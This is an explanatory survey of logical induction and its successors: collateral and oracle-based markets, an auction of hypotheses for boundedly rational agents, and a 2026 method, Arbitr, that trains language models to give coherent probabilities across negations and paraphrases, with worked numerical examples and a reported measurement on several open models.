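Collateral is by far the easiest rule to apply, but a trader with $1 can sell only about 1.18 overpriced pairs of S and not-S before its money runs out. If neither sentence is ever proved and no other trader intervenes, their prices can add up to $1.15 forever. The sequential market failed in the same way because it kept a separate account for each sentence.

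### The logic of a market with full collateral

Demski accepts that failure as a consequence of assuming less. The Dutch book argument that the prices of S and not-S should add up to $1 works only if the bet is certain to pay out one way or the other. A market without this assumption may have a different logic, and Demski tries to work out which one from the contracts the market maker could offer without risking a loss.

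Selling a share of S with full collateral leaves the trader with $1 minus the value of the share, and Demski treats this position as the contract for not-S. If S costs 60 cents, this contract is worth 40 cents. The 15-cent trade can therefore arise only if the market lists not-S as a separate good, with no contract connecting it to S.

For "or", Demski considers a contract that pays whichever of two goods has the higher price. If S is worth 60 cents, "S or not-S" is also worth 60 cents, although it is always true in classical logic and should be worth $1. It reaches $1 only when the price of S is $0 or $1. A second version pays the sum of the two prices, up to a maximum of $1. This makes "S or not-S" worth $1, but it also makes "S or S" worth $1 when S is worth 60 cents. Demski tentatively calls the result a logic of vagueness, suited to ideas that nobody has yet made precise.

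Full collateral also makes some prices easy to calculate. Suppose Alice wants to spend 70 cents on a good and Bob wants to put up 30 cents to bet against it. At a price of 70 cents, Alice buys one share from Bob, and her 70 cents plus his 30 cents cover the $1 of collateral he needs. In general, if buyers put up a dollars and sellers put up b, the price is a/(a + b). When traders decide how much to stake only after they see the price, the market maker has to search for the price instead.

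Demski also relaxes the continuity requirement. For example, a trader may switch abruptly from buying to selling at 80 cents, as long as it accepts any trade between the two when the price is exactly 80 cents. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that clearing prices exist for such traders, and the market maker can then choose a trade of zero at the cutoff.

Of the three rules, only the check over plausible worlds has a full published proof that no trader in the class can exploit the prices. The exchange rule is known only from Demski's recollection and the reader's comment. Demski presents the collateral market as a sketch, without a computable algorithm, and only conjectures that its contracts can approximate all others of the kind he considers. Sam Eisenstat has an unpublished version based on intuitionistic logic, which doesn't assume that every sentence is true or false.

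### Every logical inductor as a market

The published algorithm meets the logical induction criterion by running a market. In the forum post *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* (2019), John Wentworth argues the converse, that any logical inductor, however it computes its prices, has the same prices as some market containing all the polynomial-time traders.

The proof starts with one trader, T, and a sequence of prices that T can't exploit. Wentworth adds a second trader, M, which always takes the other side of T's trades. When T buys three shares at these prices, M sells three, so their net demand is zero and the prices clear the market.

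The argument so far would work for any prices, even absurd ones, but the budget rules those out. T first goes through the budgeting step, which limits its possible losses. Since T can't exploit the prices, its possible gains must be limited too, say to $40. Every dollar T gains is a dollar M loses, so M can lose at most $40. If M's budget is larger than that, M never has to scale down a trade. If the prices were exploitable, M's losses would eventually exceed any budget and M would have to stop.

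To cover all traders at once, M takes the other side of their weighted total. Wentworth requires only that the traders' budgets have a finite sum, which is not quite enough. Each trader's gains have a limit, but the limits may grow from one trader to the next. If the kth trader could gain up to 4^k dollars and had a weight of 2^−k, its weighted limit would be 2^k dollars, and M might need an infinite budget. Dividing each weight by one plus that trader's limit is enough to repair the proof, although there may be no way to compute these limits.

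The construction also allows prices other than those it should reproduce. For example, suppose the trader T from the earlier examples has demand 8 − 10p, limited to one share either way, and the logical inductor's price that day is 0.70. T buys one share and M sells one. Because M's demand is the opposite of T's at every price, 0.20 and 0.95 also clear the market. As long as its budget doesn't interfere, M could make 0.70 the only clearing price by adding 10(0.70 − p) to its demand. Total demand would then be positive below 0.70 and negative above it. The extra trade costs nothing because it is zero at 0.70.

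To add this term, M needs the logical inductor's price, so it has to run whatever algorithm produced that price. The theorem therefore places no restriction on the algorithm. As Wentworth points out, the theorem doesn't show that a logical inductor must simulate traders. It also doesn't show that a logical inductor must be slow, and it doesn't help in building a fast one, since M has to compute the prices before the market can reproduce them.

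A reader of the post commented that the published market has no trader like M. The market maker takes the other side itself and covers the ensemble's small daily gains. The reader added that the opposite of a polynomial-time trader also runs in polynomial time, so the full list already contains a trader to take the other side of every trade. But with equal weights, each trader and its opposite would cancel at every price, so nothing would determine the prices.

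*No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor*, by a forum author who writes as Diffractor, rules out a large class of algorithms, those that stop revising their prices. It describes a trader that exploits any fixed list of prices. The trader works through a tree of sentences that splits in two at each stage. Exactly one sentence at each stage is true, so the prices at that stage must add up to $1, or a trader could exploit the difference. The tenth stage has 1,024 sentences, so at least one of them costs no more than about a tenth of a cent, and one cent buys ten shares of it. The trader can gain without limit while risking no more than $1 by buying more and more shares of ever cheaper sentences.

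A logical inductor's prices converge to a fixed list of limits. An algorithm that computed those limits directly and then stopped would have perfectly coherent prices, but it would fail the logical induction criterion because its prices would be fixed.

### Sampling a world instead of setting prices

Diffractor also rebuilt the whole method around a reflective oracle, which takes a program and a number p and reports whether the program outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The program may also query the oracle. If the program's probability of outputting 1 is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random, which avoids contradictions when a program queries the oracle about its own output and then outputs the opposite.

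The oracle's questions have a time limit, which has to apply to a whole chain of questions. *Resource-Limited Reflective Oracles* explains that if each question had only its own limit, a program could ask about another program with a longer limit, which could do the same in turn, until the chain had enough time to simulate anything.

In this version, called oracle induction, the algorithm outputs a random world instead of an explicit list of prices. A world is a string of bits, one for the truth value of each basic sentence, and the price of a sentence is the probability that it is true in the random world. Let f(t) be the running time allowed to traders on day t, and l(t) the number of bits in the world. The algorithm produces a world on day t as follows.

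1. With probability 2^−(t+3), it outputs l(t) random bits and stops. On the first day this happens one time in 16.
2. Otherwise it draws f(t) random bits and reads them as a program, which will be the trader. Short programs come up more often than long ones.
3. It draws a budget by flipping a coin. The budget is $1 with probability 1/2, $2 with probability 1/4, and so on, up to a maximum of f(t).
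4. It uses the oracle to check whether the trader could have exceeded this budget in any world that was plausible on an earlier day. If so, it replaces today's bet with a statement that is always true.
5. If the trader is within its budget, the algorithm runs it for f(t) steps and reads its output as a statement about the bits, such as "the third bit is 1 or the fifth is 0". If the trader runs out of time, breaks the rules on oracle calls or outputs a contradiction, the algorithm again uses a statement that is always true.
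6. It draws a world from its own distribution, restricted to worlds where the statement holds. It does this one bit at a time, with the oracle supplying the probabilities.

The last step is circular because the algorithm has to sample from the distribution it is producing. Suppose S is the only sentence, and the random trader bets on S with probability 0.35, bets on not-S with probability 0.15, and otherwise makes no bet. Without the random bits from the first step, the price P of S has to satisfy P = 0.35 + 0.5P, so P is 0.70. Alice's 70 cents and Bob's 30 cents gave the same price in Demski's market. On day one, the random bits lower the price to about 0.68.

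All prices come from a single distribution over worlds, so the prices of S and not-S always add up to $1 and the 15-cent trade can't occur.

The traders' bets also have a simpler form. Each day the trader and the market both spread $1 over the possible worlds. If the trader put T(x) on the true world x and the market put P(x) on it, the trader's profit is T(x)/P(x) − 1. A trader that bets its dollar on S at a price of 0.70 gains about 43 cents if S is true and loses the dollar if S is false, just as if it had spent $1 on shares of S.

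Most trades from the original theory translate into this game. A trade can risk at most $1 a day, assuming that every share the trader buys is worthless and every share it sells pays out. On that assumption, selling S at 60 cents and not-S at 55 cents risks 85 cents, the amount the collateral rule locks up.

One drawback is that a trader's bet doesn't reveal its beliefs. If the trader thinks S is 80% likely and the market's probability is 70%, its best bet is to put its whole dollar on S rather than split it 80/20 between S and not-S. By the trader's estimate, each dollar on S returns about $1.14 on average, while each dollar on not-S returns only about 67 cents.

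*Oracle Induction Proofs* follows the structure of the original argument up to the last step, except that the ensemble can lose at most $2.25 instead of $2. The last step, which limits the ensemble's total gain to $1, needs no search for clearing prices. The market's distribution is the ensemble's distribution mixed with a small share of random bits. On day one that share is 1/16, so the market gives every world at least 15/16 of the probability that the ensemble gives it, apart from rounding. The ensemble's profit that day is therefore at most 16/15 − 1, or about 7 cents per dollar. The random share halves every day, and the proof shows that the profit on day t, with rounding included, stays below 2^−t dollars.

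The random bits also keep every world's probability high enough to measure. With 16 bits on day 10, the algorithm halves the range 47 times for each probability it needs from the oracle, which is enough to keep the rounding errors within the proof's bounds.

### Why the oracle is not a shortcut

These calculations appear fast because the proofs count each oracle answer as only one unit of time, but no known physical device can answer such questions in one step. The programs the oracle is asked about also have short running times, at most a constant times l³ + t³l² + fl + f log f. On day t = 10, with l = 16 bits and f = 1,000 steps for each trader, that sum is about 286,000.

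If a logical puzzle with 30 yes-or-no variables has exactly one solution, a random guess has about a one-in-a-billion chance of solving it. A program that guesses at random would need about a billion tries on average, but the oracle can distinguish this probability from zero with one question. Oracle induction relies on this ability whenever it checks that a trader's statement isn't a contradiction. To check a trader's budget, it asks the oracle whether a program that picks a random past day and a random world ever finds the trader over budget, so a single question replaces going through exponentially many worlds.

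A fast replacement for the oracle would have to solve every such puzzle quickly, and most computer scientists doubt that any algorithm can do this. It would also have to give consistent answers about programs that consult it, including the inductor itself.

Diffractor left open whether oracle induction has all the properties of logical induction. Most traders in the original proofs stay within the daily limit of $1, but the traders may exceed it in two proofs, one about learning from feedback and the other about prices conditional on an assumption. Diffractor conjectured that traders within the limit can replace them, and also that neither criterion implies the other. Oracle induction's traders can mix more bets than an original trader has time to write down, while the original traders may be able to make trades larger than the daily limit allows.

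### Bets that no proof settles

The markets described so far need a source of truth, which in the original theory is a formal system that proves sentences. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, object that such a market gives no reason to trust the formal system. The market also has no built-in rule connecting "some number has property Q" with claims about particular numbers. They propose a market in which a share is the right to play a game.

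For example, a market could trade shares in the sentence "some column is entirely black" about an endless checkerboard. The holder of a share chooses a finite set of columns meant to include an entirely black one. The opponent then chooses a finite set of rows to check. This leaves finitely many squares, so the market can check them all and pay the holder $1 if at least one chosen column is black in every chosen row.

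A simpler payment rule would check a sentence on larger and larger finite boards and pay according to the latest one. This can fail for the sentence "some column is black in every row". Suppose each column is black up to a certain row and white above it, with later columns staying black for longer. The sentence is false, but every finite board may contain a column that is black as far as the board goes. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh prove that no computable payment rule can approach the right value for every sentence once the sentences alternate "some" and "every" four times or more.

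Their market also has simpler trading rules. Traders give a separate demand for each sentence, can't sell shares they don't own, and must pay in cash. To bet against S, a trader buys not-S. If one trader buys S at 60 cents and another buys not-S at 40 cents, their payments make up the dollar that the winner receives. The two prices therefore add up to $1, and the market doesn't need a list of worlds.

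The paper calls calculating prices elementary, but its definition has a gap. Each trader's demand changes in steps, so total demand can jump past zero. Suppose one trader wants two shares of S at any price up to 70 cents, and another wants one share of not-S at any price up to 40 cents, that is, when S costs at least 60 cents. No price makes the two orders equal. An ordinary exchange would fill half of the first order at, say, 65 cents, and this market needs a similar rule.

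The paper's main theorem is that a sentence's price approaches $1 if a program can always win the game for it, and $0 if a program can always win for the other side. Many true sentences have no program that can always win for them. Their prices converge, but the paper doesn't determine to what value. In a plainer account, *Betting on what is un-falsifiable and un-verifiable*, Pallavi Sudhir calls the result weaker than hoped and admits that the difficulty of finding a winning strategy may affect a sentence's price.

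The guarantee is also weaker because Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh count a trader as exploiting the market only if its cash grows without limit. Shares that haven't paid out don't count, however valuable they may be in every plausible world. The criterion therefore doesn't need the list of worlds, but it also doesn't rule out traders whose profits remain in unsettled shares.

### Traders with shares in each other

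A short forum proposal removes the sentences as well. Each trader is a program in a list, and starting cash falls exponentially down the list. All the programs run one step at a time and can buy shares in each other. When a program halts, its shareholders divide its cash. If it never halts, the cash is lost.

Some of these programs search for a proof of a particular sentence and halt if they find one. A share in such a program is a bet that the proof exists. If the program holds 10 cents and all its shares together cost 6 cents, the market in effect gives the sentence a 60% chance of having a proof. The market no longer needs a separate deductive process, because the traders search for proofs themselves.

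The author says they have no idea whether this proposal amounts to logical induction. It doesn't settle who owns the shares at the start, how a trader values shares in itself, or how the market finds its prices.

A reader's comment on the proposal points to a deeper problem. In the original theory, a share of any true sentence pays $1, however complicated the sentence is, but here the payment depends on the program's cash. If the kth program starts with 2^−k dollars and receives no more, the programs after the tenth hold less than a tenth of a cent in total. The market could misprice all of them, and so be wrong about nearly all sentences, without any trader gaining much.

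The shares also pay out according to provability rather than truth. If the axioms prove neither S nor not-S, neither proof search halts, and shares in both programs are worthless. A trader that knew this would pay nothing for either, whereas a logical inductor's prices for S and not-S would still approach a total of $1.

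## Replacing the market with an auction between hypotheses

A logical inductor produces probabilities, and an agent needs a way to turn them into choices. Scott Garrabrant, lead author of the original theory, showed in 2017 that the obvious method can fail. In that method, the agent uses the market's prices to estimate its reward if it takes each option, then takes the option with the highest estimate.

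In his example, an agent chooses between 5 and 10 points. Suppose the market's prices imply that taking the 10 would earn nothing, so the agent takes the 5. A trader with a more accurate prediction can bet on what happens if the agent takes the 10, but as a reader of the post explains, the market cancels this conditional bet when the agent takes the 5. The trader gains nothing, the price stays wrong, and the agent may keep taking the 5 forever.

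In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (2023), Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer replace the market with an auction in which programs compete for the right to make the decision. They call an agent that meets their criterion a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA).

### Promises and tests

In each round the agent faces a decision problem, which is a finite set of options. It chooses one and receives a reward between 0 and 1, measured in dollars in the examples below. It never learns what reward the other options would have given, and the theory doesn't assume that there is a fact about this. Each choice is judged only by the current round's reward, so an option with a high reward now is good even if it lowers the next thousand rewards.

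A hypothesis is a program that recommends an option in each round and promises a reward for it. The agent also gives an estimate of what its own choice will pay. The criterion has two parts:

- **No overestimation.** The average of (estimate − reward) over the first T rounds must be at most zero in the limit as T grows.
- **Coverage.** If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it and found it wanting. A test is a round in which the agent takes the option that the hypothesis recommends. The running total of (reward − promise) over these tests must fall without limit, as measured in the rounds where the hypothesis promises more than the agent.

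Each part is trivial to satisfy alone. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and an agent that always estimates 1 satisfies the other part because no hypothesis can promise more. To satisfy both, the agent has to match every promise that holds up and then earn what it has estimated.

Oesterheld and colleagues illustrate this with bets on π. In round t the agent chooses between a guaranteed sum x, which varies from round to round, and an option that pays $1 if the binary digit of π at position 2^t is 1. One hypothesis always recommends the guaranteed sum and promises exactly x. It keeps every promise, so from some round on the agent's estimate must be at least x. Another always recommends the bet on the digit and promises 49 cents. If the agent can't predict the digits, tests of this hypothesis pay 50 cents on average. The total of reward minus promise therefore rises, so the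 estimate must also reach at least 49 cents. Further hypotheses promise 49.9 cents, 49.99 cents and so on, so the estimate has to approach the larger of x and 50 cents.

The agent must then earn that much on average. It can do so only if, in all but a vanishing share of rounds, it takes the digit when x is below 50 cents and the fixed sum when x is above.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that an agent that drops the promises and follows whichever program has earned the most when tested can favor a worse program. Suppose the options are sums of money, and one program always takes the largest while another takes the smallest sum above 50 cents. If the agent happens to test the first on a choice between 30 and 40 cents, and the second on a choice between 60 and 90, the worse program earns 60 cents and the better one earns 40. With promises, the better program promises 40 cents in the first case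 and 90 in the second. It is right both times, so the agent can't keep rejecting it.

### Six rounds of the auction

The construction gives each hypothesis an account. In every round, each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or its account balance if that is less. The highest bidder pays its bid, the agent takes the option that bidder recommends, and the reward goes into the bidder's account. The winning bid is the agent's estimate for the round.

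Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance in every round, whether it wins or not. Each hypothesis's allowances must add up to infinity, but the average total paid out per round must go to zero. In the paper's example, the ith hypothesis on the list receives 1/(n·i²) dollars in round n.

Suppose one hypothesis promises 50 cents and recommends an option that pays 50 cents, while a second promises 90 cents and recommends an option that pays 20 cents. Both start with $1 to keep the example short, although the paper starts accounts at zero. The table shows the account of the 90-cent hypothesis, which is second on the list and so receives 1/(4n) dollars in round n.

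| Round | Account before | Its bid | Rival's bid | Reward to the agent | Allowance | Account after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.20 | 0.250 | 0.550 |
| 2 | 0.550 | 0.550 | 0.500 | 0.20 | 0.125 | 0.325 |
| 3 | 0.325 | 0.325 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.083 | 0.408 |
| 4 | 0.408 | 0.408 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.063 | 0.471 |
| 5 | 0.471 | 0.471 | 0.500 | 0.50 | 0.050 | 0.521 |
| 6 | 0.521 | 0.521 | 0.500 | 0.20 | 0.042 | 0.242 |

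The 90-cent hypothesis wins twice and then has too little money to outbid its rival. By round 6 it has saved enough allowance to win again, but it immediately loses that money. It next wins in rounds 19, 62, 205 and 680, so each wait is more than three times as long as the one before. The 50-cent hypothesis gets back exactly what it pays and never runs short of money.

Over the first 1,000 rounds, the agent makes the bad choice seven times, which costs it 30 cents each time, and earns an average of 49.8 cents a round. It can never stop these tests completely, because a hypothesis with a poor record may just have been unlucky.

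The same bookkeeping proves the construction meets the criterion. When a hypothesis wins, its account changes by the reward minus the agent's estimate. No account goes below zero, so the agent's total overestimation can't exceed the money handed out. In the example it comes to about $2.57 after 1,000 rounds, or a quarter of a cent per round. For coverage, a hypothesis can promise more than the agent's estimate only when its account holds less than its promise, and so less than $1. If this keeps happening while its allowances add up to infinity, it must have lost an unlimited amount in tests.

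### The running-time theorem

Suppose a program can list all the hypotheses, and each takes time O(g(t)) in round t, where g grows at least as fast as log t. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that some BRIA covers the whole list and runs in time O(g(t)q(t)). Here q can be any function that grows without limit, however slowly, as long as the agent can compute it in time O(g(t)). For example, if the hypotheses run in quadratic time, the agent can run in time t² log log t.

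The agent gets this speed by admitting hypotheses slowly. A hypothesis with no money can't bid, so the agent doesn't need to run it before its first allowance. In each round the agent runs the hypotheses admitted so far, finds the highest bid and updates the accounts. If the kth hypothesis joins in round 2^(2^k), only four have joined by round one million.

A second theorem shows that the extra factor q can't be removed. If the agent itself ran in O(g(t)), some hypothesis on the list could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise $1. The agent would never take that option in those rounds, so it would never test the hypothesis. (The theorem assumes that the agent has at least two options and an estimate below $1 in infinitely many rounds.)

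On the podcast AXRP (2023), Oesterheld explained that the auction is much faster than logical induction because it doesn't need to search for clearing prices. Each bid is a single number that doesn't depend on the other bids, so with ten hypotheses the agent just compares ten numbers.

The auction also does not need the list of plausible worlds, because the reward settles the winner's account before the next round begins, so no open bets need valuing. The theory assumes that this reward arrives. It can handle a bet on a remote digit of π only if something outside the agent computes the digit and provides the reward. A bet on an unproved conjecture would leave the account open.

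The theorem leaves two practical questions open, one of which is the size of the constants. A program that takes t² steps and one that takes a billion times t² steps both run in O(t²), but the agent has to delay the slower one until q(t) is large enough to cover its running time. Under the schedule above, the tenth hypothesis would join in round 2^1024, a number with 309 digits.

The other is how long the agent takes to learn. Suppose the agent usually earns 50 cents, and the tenth hypothesis on the list correctly predicts that another option pays 60. That hypothesis must accumulate just over 50 cents before it can win an auction. With the paper's example allowance, starting from zero, this takes about 3 × 10^21 rounds even if it joins in the first round. The fifth hypothesis would need about 150,000 rounds and the third about 50.

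A larger allowance speeds this up. If the factor 1/n becomes 1/√n, which the rules permit, the tenth hypothesis needs only about 660 rounds. But misleading hypotheses get the extra money too, so the limit on average overestimation after 10,000 rounds is 3.3 cents per round instead of 0.16 cents. Oesterheld described this trade-off on AXRP, saying that an agent that quickly explores everything finds good hypotheses sooner but also spends more time on nonsense.

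### What the agent is sure to earn

Oesterheld and colleagues prove lower bounds on the agent's average reward. If an efficient program can identify an option in each round and compute a reward that the option is guaranteed to give, a BRIA receives at least that reward on average in the limit. The proof uses a hypothesis that recommends the option and promises the guaranteed reward. Because the option always gives at least the promised reward, the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely often.

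The result protects the agent against Dutch books in the long run. If the agent always has the option to keep its money, it will on average end up with at least that much.

A similar theorem covers options whose rewards are random, or look random to an agent with limited computing power. The agent earns at least the average reward of such an option if an efficient program can find the option and compute the average. The digits of π are the standard example of apparent randomness, though nobody has proved that they are hard to predict in this sense.

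These results also hold when the environment predicts the agent. Suppose one option pays 50 cents, and the other pays $1 if the agent's program chooses the 50 cents and nothing otherwise. An agent that knew its choice in advance would always see a better option and have to choose that instead, which is a contradiction. A BRIA learns that the second option pays nothing whenever the BRIA chooses it. The first option always pays 50 cents, so the BRIA ends up taking it in nearly every round.

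The usual standard for learning from expert advice is regret, the difference between what the agent earned and what the best expert's advice would have earned with the rewards held fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues object to it with a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about an agent whose choice someone has predicted. Let p be the probability that the agent takes option A. Option A pays 1/4 + p/2, and option B pays p/4 more than A. The agent's expected reward is

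1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4,

which rises from 25 cents at p = 0 to 75 cents at p = 1. The regret is p²/4, which is lowest at p = 0. An agent that minimizes regret therefore learns to take B and earns 25 cents, while a BRIA learns to take A and earns 75.

Standard reinforcement learning has a related limitation. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues show that learners that estimate the value of each action can't settle on a policy unless its actions are the best ones given that policy. So they can't settle on always taking A, because an agent known to take A would find 25 cents more in B.

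Many philosophers would defend taking B, and Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that the right choice in Newcomb's problem is controversial. They also object to regret because keeping it low can require random choices that the environment can't predict. They concede that artificial agents can nearly always make such choices in practice, so this objection is one of principle.

### Two agents in a game

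A player in a game also faces an environment that reasons about it. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which both players get 75 cents if they cooperate and 25 cents if they defect, and a lone defector gets $1 while the other player gets nothing. If an agent plays against an exact copy of itself, both always make the same choice. A hypothesis that recommends defecting and promises $1 therefore receives only 25 cents whenever it wins the auction. One that recommends cooperating and promises 75 cents receives that amount, so the agents learn to cooperate.

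For agents that aren't copies, Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, meaning a result that allows a wide range of outcomes in a game. A player's safe reward is the reward it can secure with a fixed choice, whatever the other player does (25 cents here). For any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their safe rewards, there are two BRIAs whose play comes as close to that pattern as desired. Conversely, two BRIAs always earn at least their safe rewards on average.

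The proof shows that the criterion determines little about the agents' behavior. To get cooperation, both agents could estimate 50 cents in every round and cooperate in 90% of rounds, which earns them at least 67.5 cents on average. They use the other 10% to test hypotheses. The criterion lets them choose their test rounds, so they can follow a shared schedule in which one agent defects whenever the other tests. Each test then pays at most 25 cents, and every hypothesis that promises more than 50 cents fails, including one that promises 75 cents for cooperating and would be right in nine rounds out of ten.

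The theorem therefore shows that cooperation is possible, but not that two separately built agents would reach it. Oesterheld said on AXRP that the agents in his experiments generally learned to defect, although their hypotheses were simple and didn't try to coordinate across agents. Hypotheses that can tie their choices to unrelated noise, such as the value of one pixel in an image, can also break up cooperation. For this reason, different versions of the paper contain different results, and in some the agents reach a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. Oesterheld said he was still unsure what to conclude.

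### What the auction can't provide

A logical inductor has a price for every sentence, while the auction gives only one estimate per round, for the option the agent takes. The losing bids can't serve as estimates for the other options, because a bid may reflect only how much money a hypothesis has. In round 4 of the example, the 90-cent hypothesis bids 41 cents for an option that pays 20 because that is all it has in its account. Without prices for unsettled sentences, the agent also has nothing to keep coherent. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger criterion could restore the coherence of logical induction.

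AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, suggested that one could recover beliefs by having the agent choose them, each day picking a probability for some sentence from a list of 100 probabilities. Oesterheld replied that this gives much weaker results than logical induction, in which the price of a sentence converges. If the agent has to name the highest price it would pay for a share that pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, it learns to say 50 cents in nearly all rounds. But the auction requires it to keep testing hypotheses that recommend other prices, so it also gives every other answer infinitely often.

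Testing hypotheses is also riskier for the agent than for a market. A market can give an untried trader a tiny stake, which hardly moves the prices, and let it grow rich if it is right. In the auction, the agent must follow a recommendation completely or not at all. If a hypothesis has saved enough to make the highest bid, the agent takes the action it recommends, even if that action is disastrous. The theory limits the damage by assuming that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and by ignoring effects on later rounds, but neither simplification is valid for an agent that can ruin itself.

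In return, the agent can draw on specialists. A hypothesis can bid only on a rare type of problem, say one that comes up once in 10,000 rounds, and promise nothing in other rounds. The agent has to match the hypothesis's record only on that type of problem. Traders in logical induction can specialize in the same way, whereas methods that minimize regret generally learn only which expert is best overall.

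### Plans that take several rounds

An agent that values future rewards needs a different payment rule. Oesterheld suggested on AXRP that hypotheses could bid for the discounted sum of current and later rewards. With a discount of 10% per round, the winner of today's auction would receive today's reward in full, 90% of tomorrow's, 81% of the next day's and so on. He thought this would probably work but hadn't analyzed it in detail. However, a hypothesis with a 100-step plan may lose the auction at step 50 to one that recommends nonsense, so it has to lower its first bid and may then never win the chance to start its plan.

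The auction could sell whole plans instead of single choices, but it would need rules for resale. Suppose a plan pays 90 cents if a coin tossed halfway through lands heads and 10 cents if it lands tails, so it is worth 50 cents at the start. If a rival can force the buyer to sell for 51 cents after seeing the coin, it will do so only after heads. The buyer then gets 51 cents or 10 cents, about 30 on average, and would lose money by bidding 50. If nobody can force a sale, a hypothesis that became rich early can hold on to long plans and keep better ones from being tried.

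The forum post *infra bayesian haggling* continues the work on game results by looking for a learning rule that would narrow the range of outcomes a folk theorem allows. The proposal's typical outcome in a two-player game is Pareto-efficient, meaning that neither player could do better without the other doing worse. The argument that a learning algorithm would reach such outcomes is still informal, and the post doesn't offer even a precise conjecture. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey written for mathematicians, describes games between agents that can read each other's programs as almost entirely unexplored. Such agents may need degrees of confidence about what another program will do before they can prove it, and the survey presents logical induction as a way to provide them.

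## Training a language model against a small class of traders

A market that has to withstand only a few simple traders does not need to search for clearing prices. If the class of bets is small enough, a program can calculate the traders' best profit exactly, and training can reduce it. Arbitr, a training method from a single-author preprint of September 2026, applies this idea to language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next word of a text. A language model gives a probability to each possible answer to a yes-or-no question. Arbitr treats these probabilities as prices, lets a trader bet against them, and adds the trader's profit to the error that training reduces.

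### Profit per unit staked

Arbitr classifies traders by how many logically related statements they may combine in one bet. A level-2 trader bets on pairs, such as S and not-S, or two phrasings of the same claim. A level-3 trader can also bet on triples, such as "Anna is taller than Ben", "Ben is taller than Carl" and "Anna is taller than Carl". The only profit counted is what the trader makes under every possible combination of truth values, so these bets are Dutch books.

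Suppose a model prices S at 0.7 and not-S at 0.5. The trader sells one share of each, collects $1.20 and will owe $1, so it is certain to gain 20 cents. Arbitr measures profit per unit staked and counts each share bought or sold as one unit, so the profit here is 0.1. This is half the difference between the sum of the two prices and 1, and Arbitr's training formulas include this division by two.

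In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) use the same stake rule and prove that the best sure profit per unit equals the largest correction any price needs to reach the nearest coherent prices. Here the nearest coherent prices are 0.6 and 0.4, so each price needs a correction of 0.1, which confirms the smaller figure.

For one claim in two phrasings, the profit is half the difference between the two prices. No pair can yield more than 0.5.

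### Small bets and full coherence

Prices for a group of statements are coherent if some probability distribution over the possible truth values produces them. According to Arbitr's ladder theorem, no level-k trader can exploit a set of prices exactly when the prices for each group of k statements, taken on its own, are coherent.

An example from *Quantitative Logic Reasoning* (Finger, 2019) shows how a level-3 trader can exploit prices that a level-2 trader can't. A doctor believes that a disease requires at least two of three genes, and finds each gene in 60% of patients. Any two of these figures are consistent, since 20% of patients could have both genes, 40% only the first and 40% only the second, so a level-2 trader finds nothing to bet on. All three figures together are inconsistent, because if every patient has at least two genes, the percentages must add up to at least 200, and they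 add up to 180. A trader that buys a share in each gene at these prices pays $1.80 and receives at least $2, a sure profit of at least $0.20, or about $0.067 per share.

The lower levels take little computation to check. A hundred statements form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, and a triple has at most eight combinations of truth values, while all hundred statements together can have 2^100. Finger explains that the full check is NP-complete. If k prices are coherent, a list of at most k + 1 combinations with their weights proves it, and anyone can verify the list quickly, but nobody knows a quick way to find it in general. When all the prices are 1, the full check amounts to deciding whether the statements can all be true together, which is the satisfiability problem, the standard hard problem in logic.

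Even a small group of statements is hard to handle if they come from ordinary prose, because the program needs the possible combinations of their truth values. Arbitr builds its statements from templates, so their logical relations are known in advance.

### One claim in two phrasings

Training on text rewards a model for matching how often each word follows a given context. Suppose "yes" follows the question "Is the first river longer than the second?" in 70% of the texts that contain it, while "true" follows "True or false: the first river is longer than the second" in only 50%. The best possible predictor reproduces both frequencies. A trader can sell the claim at 0.7 in one phrasing and buy it at 0.5 in the other, for a profit of 0.2 per unit whether or not the claim is true.

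Arbitr proves that the exact optimum of next-word training can have such gaps, so a bigger model or more text of the same kind would not close them.

The gap is a fault only if each number is read as the probability that the claim is true. As forecasts of text, both are right, because they concern different documents. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) had already proposed using the same profit as a training penalty, without experiments. It counts differences between paraphrases as violations, but proposes testing consistency only within one assigned role, because it isn't clear that a model's answers in two different roles should agree. If a phrasing in effect gives the model a different role, both prices may be reasonable.

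### A measurement that met its own stopping rule

Before training anything, the author measured how much a trader could earn against existing models. The author had decided in advance to end the project if the median profit was below 0.05 for every model and format.

The test used 600 groups of statements of five types: negations, paraphrases, "and" statements, chains of comparisons, and if-then reasoning, which was an exploratory addition. Some groups concerned fictional things and others real heights, lengths and capitals. Each question appeared as a Russian yes-or-no question, an English true-or-false question and a Russian numbered choice, with and without an irrelevant remark. The price was the probability the model gave to the first piece of the answer. Each model answered 9,360 questions.

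The first row of the table gives the measure the rule referred to. The author worked out the other rows afterwards, without the numbered-choice format or the irrelevant remarks.

| | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | SmolLM3, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median profit, registered measure | 0.024 | 0.000 | 0.0001 | 0.019 |
| Negation, Russian (median) | 0.472 | 0.177 | 0.038 | 0.052 |
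| Negation, English (median) | 0.165 | 0.001 | 0.105 | 0.117 |
| Russian against English (mean) | 0.151 | 0.021 | 0.064 | 0.070 |
| Claims with a profit above 0.25 across the two | 25% | 4% | 13.3% | 7.5% |

All four models fell below the threshold, so the project should have ended under its own rule. The author accepted the result for that measure, then looked for patterns in the same data and designed the training experiments around them. The reasons for continuing therefore come from an unplanned analysis.

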